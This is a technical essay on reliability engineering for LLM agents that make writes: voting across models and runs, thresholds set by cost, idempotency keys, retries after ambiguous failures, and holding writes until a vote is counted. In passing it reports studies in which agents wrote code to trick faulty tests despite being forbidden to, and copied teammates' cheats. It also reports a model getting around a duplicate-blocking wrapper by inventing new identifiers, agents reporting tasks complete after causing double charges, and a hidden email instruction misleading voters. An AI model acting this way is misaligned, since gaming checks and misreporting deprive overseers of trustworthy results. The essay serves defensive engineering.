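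Both values of ρ come from Li and Hai's measurements. They had 28 language models, 20 open and eight commercial, approve or reject 1,557 items in four screening tasks: checking claims against evidence, looking for planted errors in mathematics solutions, reviewing computer programs and judging whether answers to trivia questions were true. Each model voted on each item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7. The average correlation between models from different developers was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't.

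Between repeated votes by the same model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Li and Hai score a committee by adding the share of good items it rejects to a weighted share of the bad items it accepts. Taking a majority of three votes from one model improved that score by a negligible 0.001 on average.

The design probably exaggerates the problem for agents. The models had to answer in one word without reasoning first, which limits how much repeated samples can differ. Li and Hai repeated part of the fact-checking task with five models that could reason before voting, and the correlation between votes by the same model fell to 0.80. That estimate is based on little data, and its margin of error runs from 0.60 to 0.98. If each vote is 90% accurate and the correlation is 0.80, the majority is wrong 7.6% of the time even with an unlimited number of votes.

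Votes on an agent's next action also have a source of correlation that votes on a one-word verdict lack, because every proposed action starts from the same history. If the support agent opened the wrong customer's account three steps ago, all ten proposals may credit that account. An email with a hidden instruction can have the same effect, since every voter reads it. When the vote is unanimous, a harness that acts on wide margins will execute the write immediately.

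### Stricter thresholds for costly mistakes

A simple majority treats wrongly approving a write and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad. That rarely suits an agent with write access, because a payment to the wrong person usually does more harm than a short delay to a correct one. The operator can set the balance between these errors with a k-of-n rule, under which the harness carries out a write only if at least k of n voters approve it. With five voters, a majority is 3-of-5 and unanimity is 5-of-5.

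Li and Hai choose k by minimizing this loss:

loss = chance of rejecting a good write + κ × chance of accepting a bad one

The weight κ is the ratio of bad proposals to good ones, multiplied by the harm from accepting a bad proposal divided by the harm from rejecting a good one. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 approvals affects only proposals with exactly k approvals, which are now rejected. This reduces expected harm if a good proposal's probability of getting exactly k approvals is less than κ times a bad proposal's.

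If five independent voters each approve 90% of good credits and 10% of bad ones, exactly three approvals are nine times as likely for a good credit as for a bad one, and exactly four are 729 times as likely. The best threshold is therefore a majority if κ is between 1/9 and 9, four approvals if κ is between 9 and 729, and unanimity above that. If one proposed credit in ten is wrong, and paying the wrong person is 100 times as costly as delaying a correct credit, κ is 0.1 × 100 / 0.9, or about 11, so the operator should require four approvals.

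Requiring a unanimous vote still helps when errors are correlated, but much less than it would if they were independent. Five independent voters with a 10% error rate would unanimously approve a bad write once in 100,000 times. Under Li and Hai's model, the figure is about 0.9% at ρ = 0.58 and 3.3% at ρ = 0.84. Those rates are well below the 6.3% and 8.7% that a majority vote would let through, but far above the one in 100,000 that an operator assuming independence would plan for. Requiring unanimity would also block 41% of correct writes if the voters were independent.

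Li and Hai found that choosing the voting threshold by cost and correlation reduced the loss on held-out items by 15.7% compared with a majority vote. About four-fifths of that gain came from accounting for costs, which any operator can do without measuring a correlation. When the committee consisted of repeated votes by one model, the total gain was only 2%. As the correlation between votes approaches 1, every threshold gives the same result as asking once.

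In their model, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval if voters share more errors on bad cases than on good ones. In one example with nine voters, eight approvals point more strongly to a good case than nine do, because unanimous approval is typical of bad cases that mislead every voter.

### Declining to act when runs disagree

An operator can apply the same idea to whole runs by accepting a result only when the runs agree. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, which also included the temperature test described earlier, Aman Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, for 8,000 runs. Each question required the agent to find and combine facts from several documents. The table compares a single run, a majority vote among three runs, and a rule that gives an answer only if all three agree.

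| Model | One run | Vote among three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points. Using all ten runs raised the gain to 4.4 points for Llama, but Gemini did slightly worse than with one run. Requiring agreement raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini, which gained about one. This higher accuracy applies only to the questions the agent answered, which tend to be easier. For an operator who worries about wrong actions, the share of all questions answered wrongly is a better measure. It fell from 18.5% to 7.5% for Claude and from 20.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Right answers also fell, from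 81.5% to 54.3% of all questions for Claude, so the operator needs another way to handle the unanswered questions, such as sending them to a person.

Mehta attributes the weak results of voting to early mistakes. An agent that searches for the wrong person in its second step bases the rest of the run on that search, and other runs often make the same choice. On between 5.5% and 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took nearly the same path every time and reached an answer that was marked wrong. Checking whether the runs agree can't catch these cases. They made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which suggests that disagreement between runs reveals a smaller share of the errors when a model is more consistent. Some of these answers were correct but marked wrong, such as "Pasek and Paul" when the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul".

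Mehta's agents could only search, retrieve a document and submit an answer. They changed nothing, so the only loss from declining to answer was computing time. Mehta notes that tools with shared state, such as a database that earlier runs have modified, would violate the method's assumption that runs are independent. With such tools, two runs may give different reports even when both interpreted the task correctly, or the same report because one treated the other's mistake as correct.

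Declining when whole runs disagree also comes too late on a live system, because the runs have already credited the accounts. The rule is useful for writes when it applies to proposed writes, so that a disagreement stops the write before the harness sends it.

A vote on final reports also misses whatever the reports leave out. Three runs could agree on the $40 credit even though one of them had also closed a support ticket without reporting it.

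### Different models and smaller steps

Using models from different developers restores some independence between votes. In Li and Hai's fact-checking task with reasoning allowed, the correlation between different models was 0.38, compared with 0.80 for one model resampled. If each vote is 90% accurate, that lowers the error rate of a majority vote with unlimited votes from 7.6% to 1.9%.

The benefit was smaller among the strongest models. On the trivia questions, the eight commercial models had an average correlation of 0.76 even when they could reason first. After adjusting for capability, Li and Hai also found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same developer and pairs from different developers. An operator therefore has to measure independence on cases with known answers rather than infer it from the vendors' names. Increasing the committee from three different models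 to 25 reduced the loss in three of the four tasks but slightly increased it in mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than guessing.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams of models beat the average of their members but did not beat their strongest member on questions with one right answer. Extra checking brought a similarly modest gain in *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where reviewers examined each proposed program. Going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy on a coding benchmark from 84.6% to 85.8% but used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

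*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes an alternative to counting votes. A model finds the point where the voters' reasoning diverges and compares the evidence on each side. This can recover a correct answer that only a minority of voters gave, but it can't help when every voter makes the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to examine.

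The strongest evidence for voting comes from splitting a task into very small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate question to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, which received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software kept drawing answers until one of them was ahead of every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

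p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a model that errs once in 1,000 moves, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1%. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly.

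Errors on this puzzle were close to independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, no move went wrong both times. They also discarded very long or badly formatted answers, because those tended to come from muddled reasoning and were a source of repeated errors on the same move.

The puzzle suited voting better than the support agent's job does. Its prompt contained the full strategy, each move had one correct answer that software could match exactly, and the moves were text that changed nothing outside the experiment. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason, and Meyerson and colleagues call correlated errors an open problem. *LEAD* (2026) reports results on a less uniform puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where a few moves are much harder than the rest. On those moves the model kept making the same mistake, so extra votes only reinforced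 it. This matches the formula, under which a right answer with a 40% chance per vote wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three and 1.7% of the time when it is ten.

Customer service probably resembles Checkers Jumping more than the Towers of Hanoi. Most steps, such as opening an account page, are easy and hardly need a vote. Choosing between two customers with the same name is hard, and that choice determines where the money goes.

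### Keeping voters from seeing one another

Voters can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs for problems that each had one faulty test, which only code written to trick it could pass. Their instructions forbade such code. Before submitting, an agent could read a shared file of its teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected.

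Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with unlabeled submissions, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, while 2% of the others did. If five voters can read one another's proposals, a 5–0 result may therefore reflect one agent's decision that the other four copied.

Agents can copy a bad example even when it is labeled as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still copied the approach. One likely reason is that agents can still see a method that passes the test in the rejected code. A harness that uses action voting may also leave losing proposals in the agent's history, so deleting them is safer than marking them as losers.

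The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It is still unknown how readily an agent would copy a colleague's unauthorized refund.

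Discussion between agents can also help. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when honest agents warned others about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five raised their accuracy on school mathematics from 34.1% to 61.9% when they could read each other's answers and revise their own. But the gain was almost the same with one teammate as with 29, and much of it probably came from the chance to reason, which the first round had not allowed. An operator can provide that chance by letting each voter reason privately before it votes. The harness can then collect every vote and any warnings before it shows one voter's work to another.

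## Idempotent operations and safe retries

If the connection drops while an agent is adding a $40 credit to a customer's account, a harness that retries may add the credit twice, and one that gives up may leave the customer without it. Taking more votes on what the agent should do doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about whether the billing service applied the credit.

An idempotency key prevents most duplicate operations with little effort, provided that the service supports it. However, engineers designed these keys for retries of the same request, and five runs of an agent may send different requests. An operator can give all five runs the same key to remove duplicates, but if the runs choose different payees, the money goes to the one in whichever request arrives first.

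### Why a timeout leaves the outcome open

The network can lose either the request or the reply, and the harness sees the same timeout in both cases. The account is unchanged if the request was lost, but already has the credit if only the reply was lost. Stripe's guide *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* calls this a staple problem of distributed systems. A caller can easily make a write take effect at most once by sending it once, or at least once by resending it until a confirmation arrives. Making it take effect exactly once is harder, as AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains.

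Several other faults look much the same to the caller. A request may wait in a queue and take effect after the harness has given up (a late commit). The network may deliver one request twice, creating a duplicate without any error. A batch of changes may stop halfway. A server may record the credit and then return a generic server error such as HTTP 500. Reading the account afterwards settles some of these cases, but many services answer reads from a copy that lags behind, so a credit from a minute ago may be missing.

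*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a crashed process as evidence that a write didn't happen. Once the runtime may have sent a request, it marks the outcome as unknown until information from the provider shows whether the write happened.

Some writes don't need this care because repeating them is harmless. In HTTP, the protocol most web services use, replacing a record (PUT) and deleting one (DELETE) are idempotent, but creating one (POST) usually isn't. A developer can sometimes make a write idempotent by changing the request from "add $40", which creates a new credit each time, to "set credit number 4821 to $40", which leaves one $40 credit however many times it is sent.

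### How a service handles a key

For writes that are not idempotent by nature, the caller can attach an idempotency key. A careful service handles it as follows.

1. The harness creates the key and saves it before sending the request, so that it can still find the key after a crash.
2. The service checks whether it has seen the key and, if not, records it. It does both in one atomic step, which means that no other request can come in between. Otherwise two copies that arrived together could both find the key unused.
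3. The service adds the credit and stores its reply under the key. It should save both in the same database transaction, because a crash between them would leave a credit with no record of the reply.
4. If the key arrives again with the same arguments, the service returns the stored reply and adds nothing.
5. If the key arrives again while the first request is still in progress, the service returns an error, and the harness can try again later.
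6. If the key arrives with different arguments, the service rejects the request.

Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose that a service return error 409 if the original request is still in progress, 422 if a key is reused with changed arguments, and 400 if a required key is missing. To detect changed arguments, the service can store a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum. The fingerprint may cover every field or only some, so if it covers the customer and the amount but not the note, a retry that changes only the note counts as a repeat.

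Their proposal is not yet a standard. Jena and Dalal (2021) published the first version as a working-group draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The version by Jena and Dalal (2025) expired in April 2026. The current version, the ninth, is dated October 22, 2026 and will expire on April 25, 2027 unless the group replaces or approves it. Stripe and Adyen use a header called Idempotency-Key, PayPal uses a differently named header, and Square expects the key in the request body. A harness therefore needs separate settings for each provider. Its developers also can't assume that an unfamiliar service supports keys, and a service that ignores them will add a credit for every request.

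Whether a retry is safe also depends on the provider's rules. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the company stores the status code and body of the first reply. Stripe compares the arguments of later requests with the original and returns an error if they differ. It stores nothing if the first request failed validation or conflicted with another one in progress, so the caller can safely send that request again. Once execution has begun, though, the stored reply may be a failure. According to *Idempotent Requests* from Shift, another payment service, repeating a request with the same key returns the original result even if that was a 500 error.

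Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. Chargebee recognizes repeats for only 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*). If a retry waits overnight for a colleague to review it, the key may no longer prevent a duplicate operation.

### Retries and samples need different keys

A retry repeats one decision because its outcome is unknown, while a new sample makes the decision again. When five runs of the support agent each add a credit, the billing service receives five requests. Whether it treats them as repeats depends on what the harness uses to build the idempotency key.

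The simplest choice is one key per write within each run. This makes retries safe, but five runs have five keys and add five credits. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, identifies each effect by its run and key, so it would allow all five credits if each sample counts as a separate run. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the arguments and a rounded timestamp. Five runs with separate identifiers would again have five keys. The timestamp adds a smaller risk if the harness recalculates the key for a retry instead of saving it. With times rounded to five minutes, a retry 15 seconds later would have a new key 5% of the time because it falls into the next interval.

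A harness could instead build the key from the exact arguments and leave out the run. That stops duplicates only when the arguments match, and Yagubyan's tests suggest they often won't. If five runs each write a different note on the credit, they still produce five keys. If the harness ignores the note and uses only the customer and the amount, the correct runs share one key, but a run that picked the wrong customer gets its own key, and its credit also goes through. Such a key can also block a legitimate write. A customer who is owed $40 for each of two late deliveries would get only one credit.

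Tying the key to the task and purpose, such as "ticket 4821, goodwill credit", stops all of these duplicates. Every run sends the same key, so the service executes only the first request to arrive and returns either the stored reply or an error to later ones. The table shows the outcome for each type of key, assuming the service compares all arguments and a retry resends them unchanged.

| What the key identifies | One run, reply lost, one retry | Five correct runs | Four correct runs, one with the wrong customer |
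|---|---|---|---|
| Each call | $80 | $200 | $160 to the right customer, $40 to the wrong one |
| The write within one run | $40 | $200 | $160 to the right customer, $40 to the wrong one |
| The exact arguments, if the notes differ | $40 | $200 | $160 to the right customer, $40 to the wrong one |
| The customer and amount | $40 | $40 | $40 to each |
| The task and purpose | $40 | $40 | $40 to whichever customer's request arrives first |

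In the last case, the vote is still four to one for the right customer, but the service has already acted on the first request. If arrival order is unrelated to correctness, the wrong customer receives the money one time in five. More generally, if each run has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong customer, so does the first to arrive, and paying for five runs makes the write no more reliable than one run would. A majority of five independent votes, counted before the write, would be wrong only 0.86% of the time. Acting on the first request could even be slightly less reliable than using a single run, because a run that skips a check on the customer's identity will probably finish sooner.

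The vote can determine which write takes effect only if the harness holds each run's write until it has chosen a run. The harness should still send the chosen write with the task's idempotency key, because that request can time out and need a retry.

Keys tied to a task need a stable name for each write. Numbering the writes in order doesn't work if one run sends the email first or splits the credit into two of $20. *Stop Means Stop* describes names based on purpose, such as "refund" plus the order number, which the operator's code supplies. If two different refunds share a name, the control layer refuses the second, so the mistake shows up as an error instead of an unnoticed duplicate.

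Readable idempotency keys can be a risk when sent to an outside service. Stripe advises against including personal details such as email addresses, and Jena and colleagues recommend random keys because an attacker who guesses a key might be able to retrieve another client's stored reply. A harness can follow both recommendations by generating a random key for each purpose and keeping a private table that matches each key to its task.

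### Why the model shouldn't choose the key

If the model fills in the idempotency key along with the other arguments, it may make up a new key when it repeats an old write. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) tested this in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, using agents that write short programs containing several calls. When such a program fails partway through, its earlier writes have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. They replayed 17 of these failures and let a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, continue from there. A wrapper took an identifier from the model with every write and returned the stored result if that identifier had already been used.

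The wrapper made no measurable difference. The model caused further harm in six of the 17 cases when the wrapper only observed, five when it enforced its rule, and seven when it also blocked attempts to bypass it. In a variant, the wrapper detected three repeats of finished work and reported a conflict, but the model got around it all three times by inventing a new identifier. This was a tiny test with one model and one prompt, so the exact counts mean little.

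Stronger models can be more dependable, but the wording of the prompt still matters. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models a timed-out call and told them that repeating it with its original key was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 trials. When the prompt also displayed an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 trials, used the invalid one in 11, and did not retry in the other 19. When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna used the correct key 39 times. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 used the correct key every time. A real tool log could easily contain a stray key, so it is safer for the harness to store the correct key and attach it to the retry itself.

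Trofimov and Novikov also checked whether the harness could derive keys from the arguments. They examined 30 recoveries in which an agent had caused harm after a partly completed program. Exact matching would have caught every harmful write in 14 of them, and looser matching in up to 18. But the same rules would also have matched required writes in 30 cases, for example when an agent emptied a shopping cart and had to add the same product again. Keys named by purpose avoid these false matches but require some work for each tool.

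A third of those 30 harmful recoveries involved no repeat of an earlier effect. Instead, the agent deleted something that had been there before or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Idempotency keys don't prevent these errors, because they only stop the same operation from taking effect twice. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that about 25% of recoveries after a partial failure left harm behind, with a margin of error from 16% to 34%. Nearly all the evidence comes from one simulated shopping application, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases used models from 2026.

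### What current models do after an ambiguous failure

The most detailed measurements come from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026), which introduces the LIMBO benchmark. LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve types of task include billing several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. The software injects a fault at a chosen write and records every effect in a hidden ledger. An episode counts as an exactly-once success only if each required effect happened once and nothing else was damaged. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

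LIMBO has twelve kinds of fault. In four, the request times out: it never executes, executes at once but loses its reply, executes 90 seconds later, or executes after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours. Two are HTTP 500 errors, one where the write happens and one where it doesn't. In another, a batch stops halfway, and in another, the network delivers a request twice. The other four are clear failures in which nothing happens, such as an outage or a rate limit. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three commercial ones. The agents could wait, check the services, ask a simulated human operator and list any uncertain writes in their final report.

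The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate. It leaves out the ninth model, GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Write executed, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Write executed, HTTP 500 returned | 8% | 47% |
| Write executed 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models almost always check the service before they retry, which works well when only the reply was lost. But if the original request commits late, the check finds nothing, the agent resends, and both requests take effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the read service to catch up and had not allowed for the time the original request might still need. When a request is delivered twice, the agent sees no error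 to react to, so only an idempotency key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate.

Li concludes that the outcome depends on the model when a check can reveal what happened, and otherwise only on the features of the service. In a statistical breakdown, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in the first group of faults but only 8% in the second, where the service's features accounted for 81%. The second half of the conclusion is a little too strong, because duplicate rates on late commits ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one recorded episode, GPT-6 Astra avoided a duplicate by asking the operator when it couldn't be sure.

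Giving agents a way to check whether a write had succeeded sometimes led to more duplicates. When a write had taken effect despite an error, frontier models duplicated it in 28% of cases with an up-to-date lookup and 31% with a lagging one. With no lookup, the rate was 13%, because the agents asked the operator 87% of the time instead of relying on a search that didn't show the pending request.

The instructions for every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve and from 58% to 71% on late commits. Everyday instructions rarely include such a sentence, so the rates in the table probably understate duplicates from the same faults in ordinary use.

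The agent's final reports were unreliable. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A vote over such reports would count a double charge as a success, and a person who read only the report would have no reason to look further.

### Why checking first can't be enough

Li proves that no amount of checking fully solves the problem of late commits. Suppose a write without a key times out at t₀. In one possible world the request never executes, and in a second it executes after a delay of δ. New effects take up to λ to appear in the service's lookup. Any policy that always completes the task within time T in the first world will create a duplicate in the second whenever δ is greater than T + λ.

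In the first world, the credit can appear only if the agent resends the request, so the policy must resend by time t₀ + T. In the second world, every lookup up to that moment returns the same result as in the first, because the original request hasn't executed yet. The policy therefore resends there too, and when the original executes, it creates a second credit. For example, if the support agent always resends within five minutes and the lookup lags by two, any request delayed by more than seven minutes produces a duplicate.

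The agent can retry safely if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, Δ. It waits until t₀ + Δ + λ, checks once, and resends only if the credit is missing. Few providers publish such a limit.

Li's second proposition is that stable keys are enough to produce exactly one effect, provided the service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats and resumes interrupted batches where they stopped. The agent resends the request with the same key until the service confirms it, so the effect happens at least once. It doesn't happen again because the original, the retries and any copies made by the network all carry the same key.

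This proof assumes that the service stores the key long enough. With LIMBO's random delays of up to two hours, about a quarter of late requests would arrive more than 30 minutes after the agent sent them. If the agent had already retried successfully and the service deleted the key after 30 minutes, the original request would add a second credit.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li measured how much time agents lose when software delays repeated writes. The software held each repeat until a set time after the original write, checked the service, and let the repeat through only if the original's effect was missing. In a separate condition, every service accepted idempotency keys and agents could choose whether to use them. Times are averages per episode, in simulated minutes.

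| Policy | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Time | Exactly-once success, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Every write accepts a key | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

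Waiting works very well when the maximum delay is short and known. It beat idempotency keys in the 90-second test, because agents occasionally forgot to use a key. When delays varied widely, one episode in six still ended wrong after an hour's wait.

Across a broader mix of faults, offering a key on every write lowered the share of episodes with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. In the 432 cases where an agent resent a late write with its original key, no duplicates occurred. The failures had two causes. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. In two others, the agent changed the key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the end. A harness that attaches and stores the keys can prevent both errors.

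Many client libraries automatically resend a failed request before the error reaches the model. When Li added such a layer without idempotency keys, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply turned into a duplicate. A library can avoid this by handling keys properly. Those described in Stripe's *Advanced error handling* can generate a key and retry automatically. Operators should check how their library handles keys before connecting an agent to it, since the model can't correct a retry that isn't reported to it.

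### Safeguards that check before retrying

Li also tested a software guard placed between the agent and the services. It attached keys where possible, checked before letting a repeated write through, blocked repeats it couldn't check, and reported unknown outcomes to the agent. The guard helped the weakest of four models most, raising its exactly-once success from 59% to 76%, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%.

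GPT-6 Sol did worse with the guard on late commits. The guard's message said it would verify before any identical retry, and the model began to rely on this. It asked the operator for help in 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and checked and then resent in 88%, up from 59%. The guard couldn't detect requests still in transit, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests attaching idempotency keys without telling the model, or telling it that an outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

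A hypothetical guard with complete information about every pending request reached only 87% exactly-once success, because it couldn't stop the network from delivering a request twice to a service without idempotency keys. When the real guard attached a key to every write, success reached 99%.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues report larger gains from a similar wrapper. It sends each write with a key and, if the reply is ambiguous, waits and runs a check written for that action. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper resends the write only if it returns false. They tested the wrapper with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in 300 runs on two simulated tasks: activating a customer's account, which includes sending one welcome message, and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, duplicates on the activation task fell from 72% to 20% and task success rose from 64% to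 100%. On the invoice task, duplicates fell from 76% to 20%.

The comparison favors the wrapper because the ordinary agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. When Li tested a version of the wrapper on models that were free to check, exactly-once success changed by no more than one percentage point for the three stronger models and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest. In a separate test by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, checking without retrying did about as well as the full wrapper, with duplicates in 20% of runs compared with 28% for the wrapper. This suggests most of the benefit comes from not resending a write that has already worked.

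An earlier study, Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), introduced testing each failure in matched pairs. The agent sees the same timeout in both versions, but the write has taken effect in only one. An agent that always retries is right in only one version, so it can't score well by luck. According to Li, Sun used 81 software-engineering scenarios and five models, which retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status lookup or a stable key. LIMBO's much lower rate for lost replies is consistent with this, because its agents could usually look up what had happened and were told to act exactly once. Sun left out delayed lookups and partly completed writes. Liu and colleagues use the same design and add requests that are still pending and commit late. In LIMBO, late commits led frontier models to create duplicates more than half the time.

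LIMBO's services are simulated, and Li decided how often each fault occurs, so the percentages describe what happens after a fault and can't show how often an operator will see duplicates. The human operator always answers truthfully, and the tasks are fairly short. Li added the keys-on-every-write and waiting experiments after registering the original plan, so they are exploratory. Each episode has only one agent, so the results show how well a key protects a retry within a run, but not what happens when five runs share a live system.

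### When a service accepts no key

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. In LIMBO's standard setup, only two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept one. Li modeled this setup on common practice and considers it generous. Where a write doesn't accept a key, the operator has to combine weaker protections.

With a conditional write, the service makes a change only if the record is still in a stated condition. For example, the support agent might ask the service to set the balance to $140 only if it is currently $100. If the first attempt succeeded but the reply was lost, the balance is already $140, so the service rejects the retry. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested retries in a simulated ticket system by losing or delaying replies. Harnesses that only resend the request repeated the write in every trial when it added an alert or updated a ticket, but never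 when it changed a case's status on condition that the case still had its old status.

A conditional write is safe to retry only if its condition can't become true again after the write succeeds. Suppose an agent adds a $40 credit by setting a balance to $140 on the condition that it is still $100. If the customer spends $40 before a retry arrives, the balance is back at $100 and the service adds a second credit. Using a version number that rises with every change as the condition avoids this. If the service rejects a retry, the agent's own earlier write may have succeeded, or a colleague may have changed the account. Conditional writes also offer little protection against repeated runs. They stop simultaneous runs from overwriting one another, but a second run that starts later can read the $140 balance and set it to $180, because the balance still matches what that run read.

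A status lookup lets the agent search for the credit before resending it. In LIMBO, agents that checked first after a lost reply still produced duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the lookup lagged, compared with 0.8% when it was up to date. Either kind of lookup can miss a credit that commits after the search. Putting the ticket number in the credit's note helps the agent tell this credit from another one for the same amount. A run that finds another run's credit can then stop, but five simultaneous runs may all search, find nothing and write.

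The harness can also keep its own record of attempted writes. It saves an entry before sending each request and marks the entry finished when the reply arrives. After a crash, an unfinished entry shows that a write may have happened. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes two ways to proceed. The harness can wait for the operator, which creates no duplicates but delays the work. Or the operator can declare the attempt abandoned and let it run again, which may repeat any writes that were in progress at the time of the crash. A crash with three credits in progress can therefore cause at most three duplicates.

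Xu's experiments show why such a record also needs a status lookup. The full system, which combined a record, keys and lookups after a crash, repeated no writes in 200 trials, while simpler versions repeated 117. With the lookups turned off, it still repeated none, but in all 100 trials where a crash followed the write, it couldn't tell whether the write had happened. The full system ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made its evidence log fail. All the trials used one small simulated service and reused 96 model responses, so the results are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how often it would work in production.

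Keeping a separate record for each run doesn't prevent duplicates between runs. If all five runs share one record and must claim an entry named after the task before writing, the harness has in effect built its own task key. The same first-come rule then applies. The harness still can't stop the network from delivering a request twice.

The confirmation email is the hardest of the support agent's writes to protect. Most email services don't let the sender attach a condition to a send, and a sent-mail folder may take minutes to update, as LIMBO's does. If the service's reply is lost, the harness can wait and check the folder, but eventually the operator has to choose between risking a duplicate email and risking no email at all. The harness can probably resend a confirmation of a $40 credit, since a duplicate would be a small embarrassment, but it should stop and ask before resending an email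 that instructs a bank to make a transfer.

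## Keeping runs apart and committing only one

An idempotency key can limit five runs to one credit, but the vote can decide where the money goes only if the runs leave the live systems unchanged until the harness has counted the votes. Each run can work on a private copy of the data, or the harness can put its writes on a pending list. After the vote, the harness commits the winning run's writes, making them final and visible outside the run, and discards the other runs' writes.

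A pending list suits the support agent. All five runs read the live billing system, and each adds a $40 credit and an email to its own list. If four lists have the right customer and one has the wrong one, the harness carries out one of the four. The outside systems receive two writes instead of ten. The majority vote's error rate now applies to the credit as well as to the report.

Many tasks are harder to split this way because the agent can't leave every write until the end. It may need to run a program it has just edited or look up a booking it has just made. The available methods differ in how much they let a run do before the commit and in which effects they can undo or hold back.

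### Branches of files and databases

A branch is a separate line of changes that starts from a shared version. With copy-on-write storage, branches share the original data and the software copies only the parts that change, so each branch takes little extra storage. Guo and colleagues mention two databases with this feature: Dolt, which has commands like those of the version-control program Git, and Neon, which makes copy-on-write branches of PostgreSQL databases. With five branches, each run can add its credit to its own copy of the accounts. If other people have changed the live accounts in the meantime, replacing the accounts with the winning branch would erase those changes, so the operator has to merge the branch or repeat its writes on the live database.

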